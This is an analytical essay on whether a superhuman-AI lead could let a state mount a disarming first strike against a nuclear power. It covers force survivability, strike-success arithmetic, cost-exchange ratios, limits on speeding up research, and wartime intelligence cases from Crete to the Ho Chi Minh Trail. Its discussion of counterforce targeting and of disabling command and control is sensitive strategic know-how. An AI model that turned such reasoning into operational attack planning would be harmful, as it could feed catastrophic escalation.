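# Whether superhuman AI could yield military dominance over a nuclear-armed great power

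## Nuclear retaliation and what it would take to prevent it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an attack or other unwelcome act by threatening a nuclear response. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and even far stronger rivals find it hard to coerce a state that could retaliate with them. A large lead in artificial intelligence might remove that difficulty. The most important case is superhuman AI, which outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, including research and planning. A state has an AI lead if it is ahead of a rival in both these systems and their military use. The lead can be measured in time or performance. If it made the state strong enough to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons, the state would have a decisive strategic advantage.

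Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, discussed deterrence in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They argue that as long as deterrence holds, AI may bring a state great economic and military benefits without letting it dominate a nuclear-armed adversary, because the state's leaders will still fear nuclear retaliation. If AI undermines deterrence, that fear will no longer restrain them.

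### How deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence depends on how much of a state's arsenal would survive an attack. If an attacker could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons, that state's threat to retaliate would be empty, however many warheads it had. A state has a second-strike capability if it can inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two opponents both have this capability, neither can attack without bringing on its own destruction, a condition called mutual assured destruction. To escape it, an attacker must target the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, which strategists call counterforce. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively is a disarming first strike.

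Deterrence still allows pressure, rivalry and even war. Following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy argues that under deterrence a contest depends less on the balance of power than on which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of escalation. He gives the example of the United States, which has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet loses its leverage on matters that Moscow cares about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. A disarming first strike would make the balance of power decisive again.

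### The forces an attacker would face

The three kinds of long-range nuclear weapons, known as the triad, are land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, and each has a different way of surviving an attack.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are kept in silos or on mobile launchers. A silo is a hardened shaft at a fixed location, so an attacker has to hit it hard enough to destroy it. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping American ICBMs, emphasizes that an enemy would have to use a large share of its best weapons on the missile fields. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and its survival depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. Missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles, also depend on staying hidden, and most specialists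 regard them as the hardest target of all. Bombers sit at known airfields and survive by leaving before an attack arrives, so American crews practise scattering to smaller airfields.

Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists publish widely used estimates of these forces, based on satellite images, official documents and conversations with officials. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), estimates that the world had roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, about 86% of them American or Russian. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes nearly all of those to the same two countries.

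The figures below come from the surveys *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, all by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026). The split between silos and mobile launchers comes from adding up the missile types in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (both 2026).

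| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | about 1,770 | about 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| ICBMs in silos | 400, in 450 silos | 126 | 343 silos, many perhaps empty |
| ICBMs on mobile launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14, with 8 to 10 usually at sea | 13, with about 2 in overhaul | 6, with one at sea intermittently |
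| Bombers with a nuclear role | about 60 | about 60 | about 20 |

The United States hides many of its nuclear warheads at sea. Four or five of its submarines are probably on "hard alert" in their patrol areas at any moment, and another four or five could reach full alert within hours or days. Each submarine carries about 90 warheads, so together they carry roughly 700 to 900. Another 400 warheads are on missiles in silos, one per missile. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons.

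Russia hides more of its force on land, with about three-fifths of its ICBMs on mobile launchers. Its missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes, so it could launch on warning, meaning after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. An attack on the silos might therefore hit them after their missiles had launched.

A surprise attack at a time of low tension looks easier against China than against Russia. Nearly all of China's warheads are stored away from their launchers, and its missile submarines spend much of their time in port. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. But Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, when Chinese crews could fit warheads to missiles. Because the launchers are in tunnels across vast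 mountainous areas, they think it impossible for even a large nuclear power to stop every missile. That judgement is based on the means of attack that exist now, and it may not hold against a country with a large AI lead.

An attacker would also have trouble counting China's missiles. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the 320 silos in three new desert fields hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading. An attacker who cannot tell a full silo from an empty one has to hit both. Counts of China's ICBM launchers also differ, with 550 in the Pentagon's 2025 report and 475 in the federation's survey. An attacker's secret intelligence would no doubt be better than either published figure, but a disarming strike requires an exact count. Counting Russian and American weapons has also become harder since the breakdown of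 New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' deployed warheads. They had carried out 328 inspections on each other's territory before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Three routes to preventing retaliation

Lalwani distinguishes three ways to remove a rival's ability to launch a second strike. The attacker can destroy the weapons before they are launched, which requires finding every submarine and mobile launcher as well as hitting the fixed targets. It can disable nuclear command and control, so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Or it can build missile defences good enough to intercept whatever the rival launches.

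Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, command posts, people and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists five functions of the American system: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, passing on and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. Under what insiders call the always/never rule, the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Someone trying to prevent retaliation aims to defeat the "always" requirement. This is harder than disabling one headquarters, because the American system has more than 150 components and some states have arranged for retaliation even if their leaders are dead.

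An attacker could combine these routes. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command networks, even one that did no lasting damage, might delay the response long enough for the attacker to find more submarines and mobile launchers. Missile defence far too weak to stop a full salvo could still be useful against the few missiles that survive a strike.

### The arithmetic of near-perfect strikes

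Suppose a rival has 300 launchers, somewhat fewer than Russia's land-based force, and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.99, which is very high for any weapon. On average, three launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the strike fails to disarm the rival about 19 times out of 20.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
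|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 3 | about 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | about 74% |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker could afford a failure rate of only about one launcher in 5,850.

The same multiplication applies across the kinds of force. If an attacker has a 90% chance of complete success against each of the silos, the mobile launchers, the submarines and the bombers, the chance of succeeding against all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. There are few submarines, so fewer attacks have to succeed, but missing even one is especially serious because each carries many warheads. Winter-Levy speaks of as many as 200 on one submarine, which is close to the design maximum of an American boat (24 missiles with eight warheads each). Actual loads are lower, at about 90 on an American submarine and 64 on a Russian one of the newer Borei class. If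 an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and sinking each of the 11 Russian submarines not in overhaul, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one escapes.

Combining the routes helps the attacker a good deal. If the first strike destroys only 90% of the 300 launchers, 30 remain, each with one single-warhead missile. If the attack on command then prevents half of those from firing and missile defences stop 80% of the missiles launched, three get through on average, the same number as after a 99% effective strike alone. An AI lead that produced good results on all three routes could therefore match one that produced near-perfect results on a single route. The chance that nothing gets through would also be the same 5%.

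All of this assumes that one launcher's survival has no bearing on another's. In practice, failures are seldom independent. If the attacker's sensors mistake one type of decoy for a launcher, they will probably do so everywhere. If one crew escapes by using a tunnel missing from the attacker's maps, other crews may have tunnels too. In the extreme case, the attacker's method either works against all 300 launchers or fails against all of them, with a 1% chance of failure. Three launchers still survive on average, but the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying every launcher and a 1% chance of facing all 300.

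For a given average number of survivors, shared failure makes complete success more likely but failure much worse. The attacker has to estimate this risk beforehand, using the same models that might be wrong. If there is a one in ten chance that a sensor model has a blind spot large enough to hide a launcher or a submarine, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however high the estimated chance of destroying each target.

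### Three degrees of success

So far success has meant complete disarmament, in which no weapon reaches the attacker. This is the strictest standard, and an attacker might settle for less.

A less demanding aim is to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level that the attacker's leaders would accept. With 300 launchers and a 0.99 chance of destroying each, again independently, there is about a 92% chance that five or fewer survive, compared with 5% that none do. Five may still be more than any leader would accept, since five Yars missiles, the most numerous type in Russia's land-based force, would carry about 15 warheads. But even if AI cannot deliver a perfect strike, it might deliver one that a reckless or desperate government would think good enough.

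The weakest result is to make the rival's leaders doubt their own forces. The attacker doesn't have to destroy anything, only make them suspect that their submarines are no longer hidden or that their orders might not get through. This could help the attacker in a standoff, since leaders who doubt that they can retaliate may give way sooner.

Leaders who lose confidence in their nuclear forces may be quicker to use them. Russia's published 2024 doctrine allows for nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical infrastructure in a way that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks that China might consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or their command. Conversely, Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and so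 less likely to overreact.

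## How a lead in AI would become a lead in weapons

Outside cyberspace, AI software can do little damage by itself. To turn an AI lead into a disarming first strike, a country would need to use AI to speed up its military research, develop better and much cheaper weapons and sensors, and build them in quantity with automated industry. It would also have to finish before its rival could copy or counter the new systems.

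Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and confident version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Once robots can do the physical work, the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, and would probably let the leading country destroy an adversary's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

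Aschenbrenner adds that even a lead of months might be enough. This is a different claim, because nobody can build new industries in months. An economy growing by 30% a year would be about 14 times larger after a decade but only 14% larger after six months. A country with such a short lead would have to rely on methods that need little new hardware. He suggests hacking the rival's military, threatening its leaders with small drones and developing new biological weapons.

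Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that disarming a nuclear power would be so easy. Nuclear weapons date from the 1940s, and the missiles that carry them can work with 1950s electronics. The weapons are not on a network, so a hacker cannot reach them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Goldstein and Salib also warn against imagining AI so powerful that it can do anything. Aschenbrenner comes close to this when he suggests that superhuman AI might deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely but does not describe how. The warning applies less to someone who starts from known technology and estimates what it would cost.

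### Known technology at much lower cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, takes that approach in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets the scenario in the mid-2030s. He assumes that AI can by then do almost all low-expertise office work and most computer programming. The AI need not be superhuman, but it works around the clock and faster than people do, and its copies share what they know. Engineers leave most of the software, circuit design and documentation to it, and perhaps mechanical design too, while they run the experiments and meet the people whose approval they need.

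The country with the better AI then builds radar satellites, underwater drones, more accurate missiles and a large missile defence, all of which rely on known technology. Pimpale thinks the cost of such systems has protected nuclear deterrence more than physical limits have. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to field the systems needed for a disarming strike.

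Pimpale's economic argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the rival buys 100 more missiles for $100 million, the leading country must spend $1 billion to stop them. But if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the leading country can stop those 100 missiles for $10 million, and the rival can no longer protect its deterrent by building more.

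| Fall in the leader's costs | Rival's missile | Leader's interceptor | Leader's spending per $1 of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 cents |

The prices are only an illustration, but they assume a hundredfold fall in the leader's costs. Pimpale's article predicts a fall of one order of magnitude, or tenfold, which would make the two sides' costs equal. (The longer study refers more loosely to "orders of magnitude".) The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile and that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival's own AI made its missiles ten times cheaper, even a hundredfold fall in the leader's costs would only make the two sides equal. A real defence would also need many interceptors for each missile, because interceptors sometimes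 miss and most of those in orbit are out of reach of any particular launch. At $100,000 per interceptor, the leader would lose its cost advantage if it needed more than ten for each missile.

But a country much richer than its rival doesn't need a favourable cost ratio. The United States has an economy 15 times as large as Russia's, so it could spend $10 to offset each dollar Russia spends and still use a smaller share of its economy than Russia would. It could not do that against China, whose economy is much closer in size to its own.

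### How far costs could fall

Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that a large fall is possible. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and he thinks AI could do most of it. Administration, which includes finance, contracts and legal work, takes another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to producing what they sell, which includes welding, assembly and materials, but also a good deal of engineering.

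If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, the companies would still pay 31% to 51% of their original costs, so their products would become only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

Pimpale replies that much of the price of a part pays for the supplier's intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest covers research and testing, a cost the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales. Military equipment costs even more because contractors have to document everything and pay for staff with security clearances. If AI reduced these costs at every supplier, a tenfold fall in price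 seems possible for specialised equipment made in small numbers.

AI seems less likely to lower the price of propellant, metal structures or anything else that factories already make by the thousand, because design is a small part of the price of these goods. Large orders would make interceptors cheaper with or without AI, but they would also make the rival's missiles cheaper.

### Faster thinking, slower testing

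Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Pimpale himself raises, limits how much AI could speed up research, the first step of the argument. Speeding up one part of a job saves time only in proportion to how long that part takes. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on testing and building. If AI made the thinking instant, the programme would still take four years, so it would be only 2.5 times faster. Any further gain would have to come from faster testing and building.

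| Thinking | Testing and building | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4 years | 10 years | none |
| 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 times |
| no time | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 times |
| no time | 2 years | 2 years | 5 times |
| no time | 1 year | 1 year | 10 times |

This matters for claims like Aschenbrenner's that AI will pack a century of progress into a decade. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners would now expect by the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and stress that nobody can yet project AI's effect on science. Even if the thinking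 took no time, speeding up the programme in the table tenfold would require cutting the testing and building from four years to one.

Amdahl's law also reduces the value of being far ahead. Suppose the rival's AI makes thinking ten times faster, while the leader's makes it instantaneous. The rival finishes in 4.6 years and the leader in four, so an enormous lead in AI produces a lead of little more than half a year in weapons. This calculation leaves out the quality of the thinking, though. Better thinking might produce a weapon that the rival's engineers would never have thought of, which would matter much more than a few months' delay.

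Much of the remaining time is hard to avoid. Engineers have to build a missile before they can fly it, and after a failure they have to find the fault, build another and fly again. Satellites have to be launched, and factories need machine tools, power, materials and trained staff. The chipmaker TSMC already knows how to make advanced chips, yet Pimpale thinks that if a war destroyed its plants in Taiwan, the United States would probably go several years without new advanced chips while TSMC built up production in Arizona. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay generally bullish about AI, notes that the Trump administration allowed three years to build its Golden Dome missile defence, and regards even that schedule as optimistic.

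The armed forces must also learn to use what they get. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that assimilation matters more than the technology, and compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. But a country seeking a disarming strike needs only a few well-funded programmes to use AI well, not the whole economy, and governments have run such programmes quickly before, as with the Manhattan Project.

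### Ways to shorten the delay

In Amdahl's law, the division between thinking and testing is fixed, but AI might change it, most obviously through simulation. If engineers can predict on a computer how a missile will behave, they can find most of its faults before they build it. This works best where the physics is well understood and engineers can check the simulation against records of earlier flights. It works less well for a new kind of sensor in the open ocean, because the engineers may not know what their simulation has left out.

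Designers can also choose systems that need less testing, either by combining proven parts or by accepting a heavier, less efficient weapon with more room for error. Sometimes they may need no new hardware. Pimpale mentions, as one secret capability a country might have, a way of turning Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites, into a radar system for watching the whole Earth. He doesn't explain how this would work, but if something like it were possible, a software update could replace years of manufacturing.

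Cheap AI labour also makes it easier to run projects in parallel. A country could build and test ten designs at once instead of testing one and then improving it. This would save time but require paying for ten sets of hardware, which a country with an AI-driven boom might easily afford. Parallel projects help less when each test depends on the result of the last.

Robots could shorten the time it takes to build weapons. Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on them, while Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on them. Robots that build more robots could eventually remove most of the limit on production, but people would have to build the first factories at the ordinary pace. A large new industrial complex would also be hard to hide from the rival's satellites.

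Together these methods could plausibly shorten a ten-year programme to two years (the fourth row of the table), which would be within Pimpale's range of two to five years. It is much less certain that they could do this for every system at once, and a disarming strike probably needs several systems.

### What thinking cannot supply

Intelligence is also less useful when the obstacle is a lack of information. Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets, which concern the physical world, from social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan. In principle, a clever enough AI can discover a technological secret without spying. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but could not prevent others from discovering it independently. AI may also get better at guessing social secrets, because people are fairly predictable.

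A mobile launcher's position on a given night depends on where its crew drove. An AI with data on the roads, the fuel deliveries and the crew's habits can narrow the search, perhaps a lot. But if the crew chooses its hiding place at random, the AI cannot predict it, and the attacker has to find the launcher with sensors, which are limited by physics. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a submarine's engine noise, which seawater distorts before it reaches a listener.

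Pimpale thinks current AI is poor at physical reasoning because people seldom write about it, and expects AI companies to solve this by commissioning training data, such as recordings of people repairing engines. Data on enemy forces is also scarce, but companies cannot pay for recordings of every Russian submarine on patrol, or of Chinese crews scattering their launchers in a nuclear crisis, which may never have happened. The attacker can test its methods on its own submarines and launchers, but the rival's may behave differently.

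Pruet and colleagues also make a good case that intelligence is itself a source of power. Some moves are traps that look attractive at first and turn out badly only several moves later. A side that can look further ahead can set traps that its opponent cannot see, and it might gain this ability quite suddenly, when its planning becomes just deep enough. Chess programs beat people in much this way. But a chess program knows the rules and can see the whole board, whereas a military planner has to guess at the enemy's forces and orders. A wrong guess at the start can spoil a long plan more thoroughly than a short one.

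### The evidence from 2026

Recent results in mathematics show how much AI can do by thinking alone. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Pimpale's study describes AI as knowledgeable but lacking in creativity, which already looks dated.

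Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof, so nobody has to build or launch anything. Almost all of the work is thinking, so Amdahl's law does little to limit how much AI can speed it up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Weapons development involves both kinds of task. An engineer can check whether a guidance program meets its specification, but working out how an enemy might defeat it is open-ended.

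Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. The researchers also ask how to shorten that wait, for instance by testing drugs on computers. A government that badly wanted a new weapon would surely look for ways to speed up flight tests too.

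A military planner's work is closer to forecasting than to mathematics. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The best four individual forecasters were still human. But Robert de Neufville, who a year earlier had thought that AI could not compete with the best people, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks it is close.

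AI has caught up with skilled forecasters very quickly, but it would have to far surpass them to give a country a large advantage in judging its enemies, and it has not yet done so. It may do so soon, or the best human forecasters may already be fairly near the limit, because so much depends on accidents and on facts that no forecaster can see. The results so far are consistent with either possibility.

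### Whether the lead would last long enough

Pimpale puts the American lead in AI over China at about seven months, and thinks it would take at least two years to turn an AI lead into a disarming strike. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would spend most of those two years or more with AI at least as good as the AI the United States had when it started its programme. China could use that AI to design countermeasures or to make its own missiles cheaper. For the United States to win this race, its lead would have to grow, or China would have to make much poorer use of similar AI.

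Pimpale gives two reasons why the lead might grow. First, AI companies now have similar capabilities partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which would be harder if governments treated those secrets as a matter of national security. Second, better AI can help develop the next generation, so a country that is ahead may pull further ahead, which he calls a flywheel effect.

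The evidence for the flywheel is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in its growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors. Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a lot of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would keep progress at about the old rate, whereas a runaway lead would require that rate to rise.

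China's weakness is in computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Aschenbrenner had expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest computing clusters, which would have favoured China.

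A country with less computing power can run fewer AI agents, even if each is just as clever. The comparison covers only two sites and is weak evidence of how much computing power either government would give to its weapons programmes. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. Amdahl's law suggests that it would not in fields where testing takes most of the time. It might in cyber operations, where testing is quick and additional agents can attack additional targets.

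Both sides would find the gap hard to measure. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute essay points out that superhuman AI would leave no such trace. It argues that leads in the contest between hiding and finding weapons are likely to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time. A government might therefore attack too early because it overestimated its lead, or never attack because it underestimated it.

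Russia is in a much weaker position than China. It has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to depend on freely available models several years behind the best. A three-year lag would be long enough for the faster versions of his programme. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that an American lead would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to protect it, but that Russia's economy and armed forces would eventually become obsolete. However, China might help Russia, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Russia also has more weapons than China does, so an attacker would have more to destroy.

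## What superior information has and has not achieved in past wars

Much of the advantage an AI lead could give an attacker is information, such as where the enemy's launchers are, what its commanders intend and whether their orders are getting through. Armed forces have had large advantages of this kind before, when they read an enemy's plans before the attack began, lined jungle roads with microphones or watched a whole army from the air. Military writers call this information superiority, meaning one side knows much more than the other about both sides' forces and plans, and acts on it faster.

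These wars are the best evidence of how much an information advantage achieves in combat, although none of them included a disarming strike on a nuclear power or a side far more intelligent than its opponent.

### Crete, 1941

In April 1941 Germany conquered mainland Greece and began planning to take the island of Crete. British code-breakers were reading the German air force's radio messages, which were enciphered on the Enigma machine. The resulting intelligence was code-named Ultra. *Intelligence Lessons Learned From The Battle For Crete May 1941* (Perlberg, 1992) describes what Ultra revealed. By 27 April it pointed clearly to Crete as the target. On 6 May it revealed the plan, in which parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, aircraft would bring in more troops, and heavier equipment would follow by sea. On 19 May it correctly indicated that the attack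 would come the next day.

Bernard Freyberg, the general in command on Crete, had about 28,600 British, Australian and New Zealand soldiers and more than 10,000 Greeks, with little artillery and almost no air cover. The Germans planned to bring about 16,000 men by air. Because the defenders were waiting at the landing grounds, they killed many parachutists as the men came down or ran for their weapons, which landed in separate containers. By nightfall on 20 May the Germans did not control a single airfield. The next day they took the airfield at Maleme and began flying in mountain troops, and a week later the British decided to evacuate the island.

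Ultra was much less useful once the fighting started. It came from high-level German messages, including the optimistic reports of pilots who had dropped their troops and flown home. Freyberg had no unit on Crete to intercept radio messages between the Germans on the ground. He could barely talk to his own troops, and Perlberg repeats a claim that another 100 radios could have saved the island. At Maleme the local commander lost touch with two of his companies and wrongly assumed that the Germans had overrun them. During the night he withdrew from the hill above the runway, and the Germans occupied the hill without a fight.

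Historians disagree about how much of the blame for the defeat on Crete belongs to the handling of Ultra. Freyberg's orders barred him from discussing it with his staff, and from acting on it unless another source confirmed it, because Churchill would rather lose a battle than the source. Freyberg kept a good part of his force on the coast in case of a landing by sea. Perlberg thinks Freyberg knew the details of the German plan but did not see how completely it depended on an airfield. NZHistory's *The Controversies*, an essay by the historian Ian McGibbon, argues that it is too simple to blame a misread Ultra signal for the failure of the main counter-attack, which was probably too weak anyway. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, attributes the German victory mainly to control of the air and a tradition of junior officers acting without waiting for orders. He also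 attributes the heavy German losses partly to Ultra, which gave the defenders near-perfect knowledge of the plan and turned what should have been an easy German victory into a narrow one.

### Midway, 1942

A year later the US Navy did better with less precise information. Its code-breakers could read parts of the main Japanese naval code, and by May 1942 they knew a large attack was coming but not where. Japanese messages called the target "AF". To test their guess that this was Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, the code-breakers had the base announce by radio that its water plant had failed. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water (Elder, *Intelligence in War*, 2006).

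*Battle of Midway* (Samuel Cox, 2017) reports that before the battle Admiral Chester Nimitz knew the target, the approximate date and the approximate strength of the main Japanese force, four or five aircraft carriers. His intelligence officer also predicted where patrols would first see the carriers, and was only slightly off. Nimitz did not know that a fleet of battleships was following several hundred miles behind, but this did not matter because they were too far away to fight.

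The forces that met at Midway were roughly equal, although people often describe the battle as a victory over a much stronger fleet. Japan committed far more ships, but its admiral had scattered them. Where the carriers met, Japan had four with 248 aircraft, and the United States had three with 233, plus another 127 aircraft on the island. Information allowed Nimitz to bring nearly everything he had to the one place where it could fight on those terms. General George Marshall said, in a remark the NSA quotes, that without code-breaking the American force would have been 3,000 miles out of place.

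The battle was chaotic. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Victory—Barely* reports that most of the aircraft from one American carrier, the Hornet, flew the wrong way and never found the Japanese. All ten of its fighters ran out of fuel and came down in the sea. American crews attacked with 51 torpedo bombers, lost 42 of them and scored no hits. Two squadrons of dive-bombers found the Japanese carriers by following a destroyer hurrying to rejoin them, and a third squadron happened to arrive at the same moment. Together they crippled three carriers. The fourth, the Hiryu, launched two small strikes that left the American carrier Yorktown sinking. American dive-bombers crippled the Hiryu that afternoon.

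Japanese planners had also received a kind of warning in a war game before the battle. The officer playing the Americans did what Nimitz later did, with similar results, but the umpire ruled the move impossible and restored the ships Japan had lost.

### The Battle of the Atlantic

The battles of Crete and Midway each lasted days, but German submarines, or U-boats, fought the convoys supplying Britain for years. In that time the British gained, lost and regained the ability to read the U-boats' orders, which allows a comparison of results with and without that information.

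British code-breakers began reading the U-boats' Enigma messages regularly around June 1941, with the help of captured documents. Planners could then steer convoys around the waiting submarines. U-boats sank about 310,000 tons of shipping in June and less than 100,000 in July. Some of the fall came from escorts, which had also begun to accompany convoys the whole way across the Atlantic.

In February 1942 the U-boat fleet began using a four-rotor Enigma machine, a precaution that HistClo's *World War II naval campaigns* attributes to the fleet's commander, Karl Dönitz. The change shut British code-breakers out until December. Allied shipping losses rose steeply, although John Keegan, in an account reprinted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, also blames the Americans' refusal to form convoys in the first half of the year. U-boats sank 89 ships in October, according to the International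 Churchill Society (2024).

| Month | Could the British read U-boat messages? | Shipping sunk by U-boats |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | yes | about 94,000 tons |
| October 1942 | no | about 584,000 tons |
| March 1943 | yes, except for about nine days | about 630,000 tons |
| April 1943 | yes, with delays | about 328,000 tons |

March 1943 was far worse for Allied convoys than July 1941, even though the British could read Enigma for most of both months. Keegan (2007), in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, calls this a paradox, since the British were often reading it in real time during the great convoy battles of that spring. HistClo's *Atlantic World War II naval campaigns* attributes the losses partly to the number of U-boats. With about 40 now on the main convoy routes, a convoy steered away from one group could easily meet another. The Germans had also been reading a British naval code. The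 Allies now had to fight the convoys through, and they could because they had more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could finally cover the middle of the ocean. They sank 47 U-boats in May, according to WorldHistory.us, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic.

The historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, quoted by HistoryNet, call this the only episode of the war in which intelligence alone was decisive. The word "alone" is hard to reconcile with March 1943. But code-breaking did matter more here than in most campaigns, because U-boats and convoys both relied on hiding, and knowing where the other side was decided much of the contest before anyone fired. Missile submarines and mobile launchers also rely on hiding to survive.

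### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The code-breakers relied on intercepted enemy messages. From late 1967 the United States tried to find an enemy without them, in an operation called Igloo White. North Vietnam was sending supplies to its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along these roads, and other aircraft relayed the signals to computers at a base in Thailand. Analysts there worked out each convoy's speed and direction and sent bombers to intercept it. The system cost roughly $1 billion a year.

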